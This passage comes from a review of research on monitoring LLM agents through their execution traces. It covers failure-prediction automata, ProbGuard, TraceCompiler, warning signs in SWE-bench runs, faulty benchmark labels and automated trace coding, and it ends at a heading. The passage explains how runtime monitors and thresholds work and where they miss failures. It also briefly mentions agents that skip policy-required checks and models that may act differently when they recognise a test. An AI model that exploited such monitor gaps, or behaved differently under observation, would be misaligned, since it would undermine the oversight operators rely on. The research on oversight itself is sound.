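The evaluation covers twelve public datasets with 184 to 8,337 runs each. The automata had 7 to 43 states and could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out runs, on average. Building one took about a tenth of a second or less where the researchers timed it. The automata are small because agents behave regularly. On three datasets, knowing the previous activity reduced uncertainty about the next one by 51% to 68%.

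Nine datasets had labels suitable for predicting outcomes. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Replay fitness alone gave about 0.50, so it ranked runs no better than chance.

Cho and colleagues then trained a classifier on labelled runs, using features from the automaton. These are the results on the fifth of each dataset that they held back:

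| Dataset | Type of task | Runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 0.94 |
| WebArena | Web tasks | 8,337 | 0.90 |
| ATBench | Safe and unsafe agent runs | 1,000 | 0.89 |
| AgentNet | Desktop tasks | 5,000 | 0.89 |
| τ²-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 0.86 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 0.80 |
| τ²-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 0.78 |
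| OSWorld | Desktop tasks | 2,166 | 0.77 |
| SWE-smith | Coding, synthetic | 500 | 0.70 |

ATBench labels runs as safe or unsafe, so that result is about something closer to violations than to failures. The retail tasks are the most similar to the refund shop, and their AUROC is among the lowest.

The classifier used more than the path. Its features included the length of messages and the rate of errors in each state, along with five measures of surprise. In a separate comparison, a score based only on transition probabilities reached 0.72 on SWE-smith but 0.45 on SWE-agent, which is worse than chance.

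The automaton's own contribution also appears modest. On telecom, a small neural network that used only activity counts, run length and the variety of activities scored 0.962 in cross-validation, and adding features from the automaton raised this to 0.969. On SWE-agent, the automaton's features scored 0.813 with a simple classifier, compared with 0.793 for features of the plain sequence. These gains may come partly from the message lengths and error rates, which the plain sequence leaves out.

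A team without labels can't train such a classifier. The closest evidence for what it could expect comes from an anomaly score that combines rejected transitions, unusual endings, excessive cycling and other departures from the usual paths. The score reached an AUROC of 0.75 on SWE-agent and 0.65 on SWE-smith. All ten of the most anomalous SWE-agent runs had failed, but so had about 84% of all test runs in that dataset. On SWE-smith, only two of the top ten had failed, about as many as in a random selection.

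Four of the paper's seven authors list an affiliation with Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software and provided the computing resources. The authors declare no competing interests. They report the weak results mostly in the appendix, while the abstract gives the figure of 0.94. No experiment measures how well the method works on a company's live traffic.

### Stopping runs early

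Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that replays each run as it happens and raises an alert if the agent seems stuck. It relies mainly on the cycle rate, which measures how much the agent returns to states it has already visited. On SWE-agent, the monitor raised alerts after 32% of the run on average. It flagged 95.5% of the failing runs, and 85.9% of its alerts were correct.

Those figures look good only because most runs in the dataset fail. Flagging every run would have been correct 84.3% of the time. Out of every 100 runs, the monitor would flag roughly 80 of the 84 failures and 13 of the 16 successes. The researchers report that flagging every run gives a slightly better F1 score than the monitor does (0.914 against 0.904). F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of failures caught.

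The reported results make it possible to calculate how many successful runs the monitor flagged on each dataset:

| Dataset | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 95.5% | about 84% |
| τ²-bench airline | 79% | about 37% |
| τ²-bench retail | 60% | about 65% |
| SWE-smith | 100% | about 100% |

Only the airline result is clearly useful. On retail tasks, the monitor flagged successful runs slightly more often than failed ones, and on SWE-smith it flagged nearly every run.

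A higher threshold works better on SWE-agent. When the monitor required a cycle rate above 0.917, it caught 39% of failures and flagged about 10% of successes. Above 0.957, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11% of failures. These alerts came later, about 60% of the way through a run on average, so they would save less work.

The same rule could be harmful for another kind of agent. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to earlier states about twice as often as successful ones (55 times versus 25), but on WebArena the successful runs did so more often (10 times versus 6). A web agent may have to go back and forth between pages to finish its task. The shop would have to test any such threshold on its own labelled runs before using it to stop the agent.

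### States that experts define

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar probabilistic model but defines its states differently. An expert chooses a few conditions that matter for safety, and each combination of true and false conditions is a state. For a household robot, the conditions might be that the stove is on, that the robot is in the kitchen and that it has been away for too long. ProbGuard uses past runs to estimate the probability of each move between states. It then calculates the probability that a run in its current state will stay safe, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold $\theta$.

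This can solve the problem of forgotten steps, because the shop can make "the customer has authenticated" one of its conditions. But ProbGuard still treats all runs in the same state alike. In the shop's log, all 100 runs reach a state where the customer has authenticated, the order is open and the agent has neither checked eligibility nor paid. In 90 of them the agent checks next, and in 10 it pays. With ProbGuard's smoothing, which here adds 1 to the count for each of the two possible moves, the probability of staying safe is 91/102, or 0.89.

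With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene in every run, including the 80 that follow run A. With a threshold of 0.8, it would not intervene in any of them at this point. A rule that blocks an unchecked refund stops only the ten faulty payments. Prediction is more useful when intervening at the last step would be too late, as when a car can no longer brake in time.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When the risk was too high, ProbGuard either ended the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt:

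| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| End the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| End the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| End the run | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| End the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but also most of the work. Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than ending runs at a threshold of 0.5. As with the enforcement of written rules, the agent can often recover if the harness lets it continue.

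The researchers also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The longest warning came 38.7 seconds before a collision, at a threshold of 0.7, but that threshold also triggered an alarm on every safe drive in the test. A threshold of 0.5 gave false alarms on 75% of safe drives. A threshold of 0.3 gave none, but one of its two warnings came only a third of a second before the collision.

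The models came from 30 runs per driving scenario or household task. The researchers calculated that a formal guarantee of accuracy would need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. Such a guarantee would still assume that the chosen conditions contain everything relevant about the past.

On five datasets, Cho and colleagues' classifier had an average AUROC of 0.82, against 0.64 for their own version of ProbGuard. However, these datasets had no expert conditions, so their version used the last activity as the state. The comparison suggests that ProbGuard depends on its expert conditions, but it gives little evidence of how ProbGuard performs with them.

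### From discovered paths to a specification

The shop may want to turn its discovered paths into rules or a fixed workflow. A frequent sequence is a poor basis for this, because two calls may often occur in the same order even when the second doesn't depend on the first. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) groups traces of the same task and turns each group into a workflow that runs mostly without a language model. It makes one call wait for another only if an argument of the later call contains a value that must have come from the earlier one.

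To establish this, TraceCompiler rules out every other source, including the customer's message, default settings and the results of other calls. If another source remains plausible, it reports the link as suspected and doesn't impose an order on the calls. This is stricter than linking calls whenever a value matches.

El Yadouni and Li tested a simplified version of this rule on 3,375 travel-planning dialogues that a program generated from templates. Of the dependencies the rule reported, 92.8% were real, and it found 94.3% of the real ones, for an F1 score of about 0.94. Treating adjacent calls as dependent gave an F1 score of 0.71, as did counting how often one call directly follows another.

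El Yadouni and Li also had a language model compile traces of an agent that requests money through a simulated version of the payment app Venmo. The workflow needed 11 calls where the traces had 34. They then repeated the compilation, each time leaving out one instance of the task and testing the workflow on it. The workflows passed 15 of 21 checks. In the instance that failed, the workflow needed a branch that wasn't in the traces, so it handed the task over. For another task, the traces didn't fully determine an irreversible action, so the system stopped without producing a workflow. El Yadouni and Li did not record which version of the model did the compiling, and they don't claim an overall saving because they didn't measure the cost of compiling.

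Data dependencies don't capture the shop's policies, however. If the customer supplies the order number, `get_order` uses nothing from `authenticate`, so no data dependency requires authenticating first. TraceCompiler has a label for actions that a policy requires, but someone has to supply the policy. Requiring a receipt number from `check_eligibility` would turn the policy into a data dependency that the system can find.

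*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) uses traces to improve the agent's prompt. The system extracts the workflow's steps from the traces and compares what the agent wrote at each step in successful and failed runs. A language model proposes features that may distinguish successful runs from failed ones, such as a stated reason or condition, and a decision tree ranks them. If the tree predicts the outcome well enough on runs it hasn't seen, another model writes corrective statements for that step's prompt.

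On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, this raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. Across four benchmarks, the method did about as well as three leading techniques that generate many prompts and test each one, but it didn't need those tests. Its output is still prose, which has no built-in test for compliance.

The method requires a label for each run showing whether it went well. In all the reported experiments, these labels came from the benchmarks' own grades. For agents without grades, David and colleagues propose running one task many times, grouping the outputs by similarity and asking an expert or a language model once which group is desirable. The shop could do this with the same refund request, but if every run skips the eligibility check, comparing the groups won't reveal the omission. The researchers add a separate check for faults that occur in every run.

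Frequencies can't replace this judgement. Ten runs like run B might be ten breaches of privacy, or might come from customers who had already logged in on the website. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that claims drawn from logs need reference criteria as well as evidence. For the shop, someone who knows the refund policy has to set those criteria by deciding which paths are acceptable.

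Reviewing complete paths is rarely practical. In the SWE-agent dataset, 2,000 runs followed 1,730 different paths, and the five most common covered 5% of runs. Even the retail agents took 1,521 different paths in 1,824 runs. There are far fewer transitions to review, and the shop's reviewer would have only nine.

The reviewer could delete the moves from the start to `get_order` and from `get_order` to `refund`. In the automaton that remains, every run starts with `authenticate`, and the agent can reach `refund` only through `check_eligibility`, so both of the shop's original rules hold. But the automaton still forbids everything the log doesn't contain, so she would also have to add the repeated lookup for the kettle customer.

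This approach fails once the shop adds a tool such as `delivery_times`, which requires no authentication. An agent may call it at the start of a run, and an authenticated customer's agent may call it just before `get_order`. Each transition is acceptable on its own, but together they let a stranger ask about delivery and then see someone else's order. The reviewer has no unacceptable transition to remove, so she has to write the authentication rule herself.

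## Which features of a path predict failure

Once the shop has outcome labels from the ledger and the complaints desk, it can compare its failed runs with its successful ones. It might use any differences to decide which traces to read, or to stop a run that is going wrong. Nearly all the large studies of such warning signs use coding agents, because benchmarks provide a label for every run. Most use SWE-bench, where an agent receives a report of a real bug in an open-source Python project and must change the code so that the benchmark's tests pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators reviewed.

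### Longer runs and harder tasks

The simplest feature of a path is its length. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three coding agents on two versions of SWE-bench and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average, counting each thought, action and result as a separate step. The gap was widest for the agent OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, which averaged 54 steps when it succeeded and 99 when it failed. The paper suggests that stopping runs early could save computing time on attempts that would fail anyway.

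An invented example shows how such a gap can mislead. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task 100 times and a hard task 100 times:

| Task | Successes | Steps per success | Failures | Steps per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Hard | 10 | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 24 | 100 | 46.5 |

On each task, failed runs are shorter than successful ones, but in the combined data they are almost twice as long. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because most failures come from the hard task, which takes many steps whether or not the agent succeeds.

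Suppose a developer sets an alarm at 40 steps, and every run has the average length for its group. The alarm flags all 100 runs on the hard task, including 90 of the 100 total failures, so 90% of its alerts are correct. These figures are high only because the alarm separates the hard task, where most runs fail, from the easy one. If the harness stopped every flagged run, it would end all ten successes on the hard task and let all ten failures on the easy task continue.

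The harness's stopping rule can also make failed runs longer. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) studied RepairAgent, which keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches a limit of 40 rounds. Only a fix can end a run early, so failed runs are bound to be longer. They averaged 40 rounds, while successful runs averaged 22. AutoCodeRover, which stops after applying a patch without testing it, had similar average lengths for successful and failed runs.

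### Two comparisons with opposite results

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) had enough data to separate task difficulty from run length. It used 9,374 traces from 19 coding agents, which combined 8 harnesses with 14 models. Nearly every agent attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once. Of these tasks, 55 were solved by no agent, 29 by every agent, and 416 by some.

The first comparison was between each agent's failed runs and its own successful ones. The failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve, as in the invented example.

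The next comparison was between different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks with mixed results. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, or 10% fewer. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%), a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

The reversal doesn't prove that longer runs are better. The agents that solve a given task tend to use stronger models, and those models may work in smaller steps. Comparing agents on the same task removes the effect of task difficulty but introduces the effect of differences between agents.

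A cleaner comparison would be between one agent's successes and failures over many runs of the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção couldn't do this because they had only one run per task. Badertdinov and Golubev analysed a collection with five runs for most combinations of agent and task, but did not use it to compare successes with failures.

Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using length alone to detect failures. If the refund shop uses it anyway, it should group similar requests by something known before the run starts, such as whether the customer gave an order number, and compare runs within each group. Grouping by how many orders the agent opened would not work, because that number is part of the path the shop is trying to judge.

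### Reading first and testing afterwards

Two runs of about the same length can consist of very different steps. On one task in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, the correct fix changes one line. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, in which it read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked the result several times. GPT-4, in the same harness, took 36 actions and found the right file, but its edits produced 28 syntax errors and it never ran the project's tests.

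To see whether this contrast holds more widely, the researchers measured three habits of each agent and correlated each habit with the share of tasks the agent solved. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that the habit predicts the agents' ranking perfectly, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict the ranking.

| Habit | Correlation with tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Waiting longer before the first edit | +0.68 |
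| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on testing and other checks | +0.50 |

An agent built on the Doubao model was a clear exception to the pattern for testing. It solved about 78% of the tasks, though only 0.1% of its steps were checks.

These correlations come from 19 agents, whose models range from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models fix more bugs, and they may also have learned to read code before changing it. In that case, the correlations could appear even if reading first made no difference.

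Thakur (2026), in *What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal*, a researcher's blog post, found evidence for this explanation. Thakur downloaded 48,580 runs by 134 systems from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. In the runs of three older models, the agent succeeded more often when it searched the code before its first edit:

| Model | Searched first | Edited first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25% | 12% |
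| Claude 3.5 | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 18% |

Among tasks of similar difficulty, the advantage shrank to one or two percentage points. When Thakur also held the model constant, the differences were one to three points in either direction. The table shows the model's influence, since Claude 3.5 did better when it edited first than GPT-4 did when it searched first.

Mehtiyev and Assunção propose a monitor that flags runs in which the agent starts editing within the first ten steps. But they also found that each agent's habits hardly varied with the size of the required fix. Claude 3 Opus started editing at once on every task, while Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness waited until about step 9.5. The monitor would therefore be less useful to a company that runs only one agent, because its runs would all open in much the same way and the monitor would flag nearly all or almost none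 of them. The finding may help a company choose between agents, but the paper gives no figures on whether a given agent fails more often when it edits early.

### Errors, repetition and ignored results

Thakur extracted more than 40 features from the traces. The main results on behaviour come from 2,904 runs in one harness, SWE-agent, which records the model's reasoning in detail. Thakur reports these results as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of successful and failed runs divided by the typical spread within each group. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d converts to an AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

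| Feature | Size of Cohen's d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of errors | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Errors increasing during the run, adjusted for length | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Variety of words in the reasoning | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Variety of words, adjusted for length | 0.59 | 0.66 |

A high error count may only mean that the agent is working through a difficult problem. A rising count is more worrying, but successful and failed runs had similar error rates until the last third of the run, when errors fell sharply in the successful ones, so this signal comes too late to save much work. It also partly measures the outcome itself, because an agent that has fixed the bug stops getting errors.

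Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In one failed run, the agent used only 127 different words out of 2,195. It kept approving its latest changes while the same error returned. Longer texts repeat more words, so the effect shrinks after the adjustment for length.

Thakur tested word variety on seven combinations of model and harness. The effect had the same direction in all seven, but its size (d) ranged from 0.22 for GPT-5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5, both in OpenHands. Other signals, including rising errors and repeated visits to the same files, were weak or inconsistent in OpenHands, where the agent writes less free-form reasoning. To measure word variety, a team would also have to store the agent's reasoning, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default.

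Bouzenia and Pradel labelled 120 runs by hand, 40 from each of three agents. About ten of each agent's runs succeeded. They recorded how often an agent's action didn't match the thought it had just stated, how often the agent repeated an action to no effect, and how often its next action ignored the latest result. In each cell, the first figure is for successful runs and the second is for failed ones.

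| Agent | Action didn't match thought | Repeated action | Ignored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% / 1.4% | 5.3% / 11.3% | 0.9% / 6.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.0% / 3.5% | 0.5% / 1.3% | 2.7% / 5.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% / 4.8% | 0% / 7.3% | 21.7% / 27.2% |

All nine comparisons show a difference in the same direction, but a threshold that worked for one of these agents would not work for another. RepairAgent repeated itself more often in its successes than OpenHands did in its failures, and AutoCodeRover ignored results more than three times as often in its successes as RepairAgent did in its failures.

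A mismatch between an agent's thought and its action can prolong a run. In one case, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix and planned to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. The correct patch was available at round 6, but the mismatch extended the run to round 38.

Still, the evidence that mismatches predict failure is weak. Only 1 of RepairAgent's 10 successful runs contained a mismatch, compared with 12 of its 30 failed runs. If mismatches had nothing to do with the outcome, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 8% of the time. The failed runs were also nearly twice as long, which gave the agent more opportunities for a mismatch. Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge that their data cannot establish causation.

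### Equal success by different routes

Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents in their benchmark traces and found that equally successful agents work differently. The agents in each pair used the same harness but different models, and their solve rates differed by no more than one percentage point on at least 50 shared tasks.

The researchers compared each pair on six measures:

- the total number of actions;
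- the share of actions spent exploring and reading;
- the number of edits to files other than tests;
- the number of test runs;
- the number of immediate repeats of a failed action;
- the number of actions after the last productive step.

For each measure, they calculated a 95% interval for the difference by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks. They counted the agents as different if the interval excluded zero.

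All 60 pairs differed on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three. As a control, the researchers split the runs of a single agent into random halves and compared the halves the same way. The halves differed on at least two measures in 6.4% of splits and on at least three in 0.8%. Random variation between runs therefore can't account for the differences between agents.

Some of the differences were large, although an interval that excludes zero does not show this. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved one task in all five attempts, but Claude averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, while GPT averaged 15.0 and 3.4. An alarm set at 40 actions would probably flag Claude's successful runs and none of GPT's.

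Changing a setting can have a similar effect. Raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to extra high increased its average from 31.3 to 54.4 actions. The share of runs in which it reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. Most of the extra actions went into exploring and reading, and the number of actions after the last productive step did not clearly change. An alarm tuned to the low setting would flag these more careful runs as likely failures.

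Warning signs carry over from one model to another to some extent. Cho and colleagues trained their failure classifier on one model's customer-service runs and tested it on another model's runs of the same tasks. The average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.88 when they trained and tested on the same model. For individual pairs of models, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.99. After changing its model, the shop should treat its old alarms as unproven until it has labeled runs from the new model.

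### Model or harness

Two studies reach different conclusions about whether the model or the harness has more influence on an agent's paths, which matters to a team planning to change either one. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model is the main influence on both outcomes and behaviour, while Cho and colleagues find that the harness shapes the structure of the paths more than the model does.

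Most of the evidence that the model matters concerns outcomes. In the SWE-agent harness, the strongest of six models solved 51.5 percentage points more of the tasks than the weakest. Changing the harness made less difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 19.4 points more in OpenHands than in SWE-agent, and Claude 4 Sonnet 3.8 points more. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between two harnesses was 0.9 points. Mehtiyev and Assunção infer that the harness matters less with each generation of models.

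Their own results make this trend less certain. They also include a third harness for Claude 4 Sonnet, EPAM's, in which the model's solve rate was 10.2 points higher than in SWE-agent. The figure for Opus 4.5 compares OpenHands with Sonar's harness, so the narrowing gap is measured between different pairs of harnesses.

Pairs of agents with the same model had the same outcome on 71% to 93% of tasks, and pairs with the same harness on 47% to 88%. The low figures partly reflect gaps in solve rates, because agents with very different solve rates cannot agree often. In SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6% of tasks and Claude 3 Opus 15.1%, so they could agree on at most 48.5%.

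The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Claude 4 Sonnet performed about the same number of checks per run in the two harnesses (18.2 and 20.0), although its prompt in OpenHands was 16 times as long. But it wrote more bug-reproduction scripts in SWE-agent and searched more in OpenHands.

Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the runs of four models on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, and it could follow every model's runs perfectly. This was almost guaranteed, because the automaton already contained nearly every transition in those runs. A better test is to build the automaton from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. In that test, it could follow an average of 96.2% of the steps on airline tasks, 97.2% on retail tasks and 99.0% on telecom tasks.

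The four models rarely made a move that another model never made, but they all had the same tools and tasks. Since the researchers did not vary the harness, the experiment can't show that the harness matters more than the model.

The two groups also measured different things. Mehtiyev and Assunção mostly compare how often actions occur, while Cho and colleagues look at which transitions occur at all. Suppose the refund shop tries two models in the same harness. After `get_order`, one model goes straight to `refund` in 1% of runs and the other in 40%, and in the remaining runs both call `check_eligibility`. An automaton built from either model's runs can follow all of the other's, because both transitions occur in both sets. By that measure the models behave identically, even though one skips the check 40 times as often. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the frequencies differ between models.

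Badertdinov and Golubev provide strong evidence that agents differ in how often they take each kind of action, even within one harness. They gave 16 agents the same tasks in five programming languages and summarised how often each agent took each kind of action and how it switched between them. They then used these summaries to identify each agent from its runs in other languages. Among the 13 agents that shared a harness, they identified the right one 88.5% of the time, compared with 7.7% for random guessing. The harness also affects these frequencies. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 used a dedicated editing tool far more often in Claude Code than in a generic harness.

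It is therefore only roughly true that the harness determines which moves an agent can make and the model determines how often it makes them, but the shop can still use this as a guide. When the shop changes models, its rules about order still apply and its list of possible moves will probably need few additions, but it should recalculate every threshold and surprise score. When it changes harnesses, it should also check that its activity categories still fit.

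To settle the dispute, an experiment would have to run every model in every harness on the same tasks and compare the transitions and their frequencies. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, points out that earlier comparisons, including those by Majgaonkar and colleagues and by Bouzenia and Pradel, used different models in different harnesses. A difference between two of their agents could therefore come from the model or the harness.

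### Prediction and cause

A feature can help reviewers find failures even if it doesn't cause them. If long runs fail more often because their tasks are hard, a reviewer may still find more failures by reading the long runs first. But a team that wants to change how the agent works needs to know how changing the feature would affect the outcome.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that checked their work more also solved more tasks. Rombaut describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026), who changed the prompt so that agents wrote more or fewer tests of their own. The share of tasks solved changed by at most 2.6 percentage points. Both results can be true, because an agent can also check its work by running the project's existing tests. But together they suggest that much of the correlation exists because stronger models do more checking.

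The same caution applies to the other signals. Thakur doubts that forcing an agent to use more varied words would help, because the repetition probably reflects reasoning that has already stalled. Interrupting the loop may work better. Thakur reports that LangChain added a loop detector to its harness, and that tuning the harness for one model raised the model's benchmark score by 13.7 points. That gain is for the whole tuned harness, so it doesn't show how much the loop detector contributed.

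A randomised experiment could show whether a feature of the path causes failures. Suppose the shop suspects that some refunds go wrong because the agent relies on order details it read much earlier. It could randomly assign each new request to the usual harness or to one that requires a second `get_order` just before the payment. Random assignment spreads difficult requests evenly between the two versions. The shop should compare all requests assigned to each version, including those where the agent never reached the refund, because leaving some out could make the groups unequal again.

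If the success rate rose from 80% to 85%, the shop would need about 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It should also check whether refusing calls makes results worse, because it lowered accuracy for most of the models in Elkoussy and Perez's tests.

For tasks that run in a sandbox, a developer can make a more precise comparison by copying the run when a warning sign appears. She lets several copies continue unchanged and has the harness interrupt the agent in others. All the copies have the same task and history, so any consistent difference in their outcomes must come from the interruption.

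### When the outcome label is wrong

All these comparisons depend on labels that can be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describe. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

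Mehtiyev and Assunção used all 500 tasks, so some of the runs they counted as failures may have fixed the bug. The problem is most serious for the tasks that no agent solved. Twelve of these needed only a small change to one file. The best agents found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten, and their fixes passed the agents' own tests. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that in ten cases the agents misjudged where or how broadly to make the change.

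In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution on some screens. It then saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reloaded the figure. The official fix restores the original value before saving. The best agent instead edited four files to prevent the initial doubling.

Mehtiyev and Assunção argue that that is the wrong place for the fix, and they may be right. But a patch can differ from the official one and still solve the problem, and they did not check for faulty tests. If the agents did fail, a monitor that tracks only reading, editing and testing would not have flagged these runs.

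Faulty tests can also distort comparisons between agents on the same task. Some agents that passed may have matched an arbitrary detail in the test, or their models may have memorized the official fix. An agent whose model has memorized the fix can edit the code straight away and skip testing, which changes the features researchers are trying to link to success. Repeating the analysis without the 82 faulty tasks would show how much the results depend on them.

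A failed run can also be labeled a success, since a wrong patch may pass the tests. Bouzenia and Pradel counted a RepairAgent run as successful only if someone had also judged its patch equivalent to the developer's fix. They relied on tests alone for the other two agents, so their results use a stricter definition of success for RepairAgent.

Wrongly rejected runs matter more as agents improve, because they make up a larger share of the labelled failures. Suppose the tests reject 5% of correct solutions. If 500 of 1,000 runs are correct, the tests reject 25 of them, or about 5% of all labelled failures. If 950 are correct, the tests reject about 48, or nearly half of the labelled failures, and a researcher looking for warning signs in those failures would be studying many correct runs.

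The refund shop could easily have this problem. If it labels a refund as failed whenever the customer writes again within a week, it will also count refunds where the customer only wrote to ask about another order. Before looking for patterns, the shop should read a random sample from each group to estimate how often the labels are wrong.

### From coding benchmarks to production

None of these studies measured how well its warning signs work on deployed agents. Their tasks are mostly bugs in public Python projects, and nobody interrupts the agent or changes the request halfway through. Badertdinov and Golubev warn that models may be familiar with the tasks or recognise that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. In production, the length of a run also depends on the customer, since one who answers every question may produce a longer run than one who gives up.

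The share of runs that fail is also very different, and it affects how many alerts are correct. Suppose the shop has a signal as strong as Thakur's word variety after the adjustment for length, and sets an alarm to flag 10% of successful runs. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the alarm will catch about 24% of failures. If half of 10,000 runs fail, as on a difficult benchmark, about 71% of the alerts are correct. If only 2% of the runs fail, the shop gets about 49 correct alerts and 980 false ones, so a reviewer would read about 21 flagged traces for each failure found.

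The shop should therefore treat the published warning signs as candidates to test on its own labelled runs. Repeated identical calls are a sensible first test, because the harness can detect them from tool names and arguments without storing any reasoning. The test should count a call as repeated only if nothing has changed since the previous identical call. Otherwise, it would flag an agent that retries a payment after an outage ends.

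Even a signal that works well will miss some of the runs the shop cares about most. The ledger labels run C a success because the refund was correct, even though the agent skipped the eligibility check. If most customers are eligible, a classifier trained on these labels could learn that skipping the check doesn't predict failure. It might even learn that skipping it predicts success, since the agent makes one fewer call that could fail.

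## Reading whole traces with language models, after the run and during it

A person reading the whole trace of run C could notice the missing eligibility check, even though the ledger counts the run as a success. She could also notice problems the shop has no rule for. But Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentRx* that annotators took 20 to 24 minutes per trace to find and classify the failures. At 20 minutes each, the shop's 100,000 monthly runs would take about 33,000 hours.

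A language model can read a trace for a few cents or less. After the run, operators can use a slow, thorough method. A model that reads the trace during the run may be able to stop the agent, but it has to judge an unfinished path.

### From notes on traces to a codebook

Reviewers who start with a list of known problems tend to find those problems. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, start without one. They automate grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers label incidents in their material, group the labels into categories, and keep adding material until it stops producing new categories. Their system, AutoTraceGT, gives each part of this work to a separate language-model agent:

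1. **Open coding.** A model reads one trace in chunks of 50 messages and carries a memo from each chunk to the next. When it finds a notable behaviour, it writes a label of two to five words, the steps where the behaviour occurs and a short quotation as evidence. In run C, it might write "pays without eligibility check" and point to the `refund` call.
2. **Axial coding.** A second model takes the labels from a batch of 30 traces and groups them into categories. It also records relations between categories and whether the traces behind each one succeeded, failed or did both.
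3. **Codebook management.** A third model compares the new categories with the codebook, which is the running list of categories and their definitions. It can add a category, merge it with an existing one, split it or flag it, and it merges where it can.
4. **Stopping.** The process ends when additions make up less than 20% of the manager's actions in two consecutive rounds.
5. **Theoretical coding.** A final model picks a central category and writes an account of how the others relate to it.

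The manager logs a reason for every change, so a person can trace a category back to the original steps. In the coding traces, for example, the category "edit application errors" began with 9 supporting members. Over ten versions of the codebook, the manager merged in proposals such as "misapplied edits" and "syntax-breaking edits", and the category grew to 84 members.

Lu and colleagues used only benchmark data. They took 1,980 customer-service runs from τ-bench, 2,000 web-browsing runs from Go-Browse and 2,000 coding runs from SWE-agent, each labelled as a success or failure. Another 200 failed runs from three other benchmarks came with experts' explanations of what went wrong. The paper reports a total of more than 7,500 traces, but its breakdown adds up to 6,180.

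On the 200 failed runs, the codebooks covered 74% to 91% of the failure types that human experts had listed, depending on the benchmark. A simpler method, in which the model read as many traces as fit into one prompt and wrote the codebook in one go, covered 55% to 64%. AutoTraceGT also produced 17 categories that were not on the experts' lists. Two graduate students judged all 17 to be real behaviours and agreed that 14 were related to failure. In one category, the agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before.

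Making a complete codebook with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, cost between $0.74 and $1.91 and took three to six batches, or about 90 to 180 traces. A sample of that size can easily miss rare behaviour. If one run in 1,000 follows a dangerous path, there is about an 84% chance that 180 random runs include none of them, and the codebook will then have no category for that path. The shop should therefore build one codebook from a random sample and another from runs it already has reason to suspect.

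### Clicking, checking and failing

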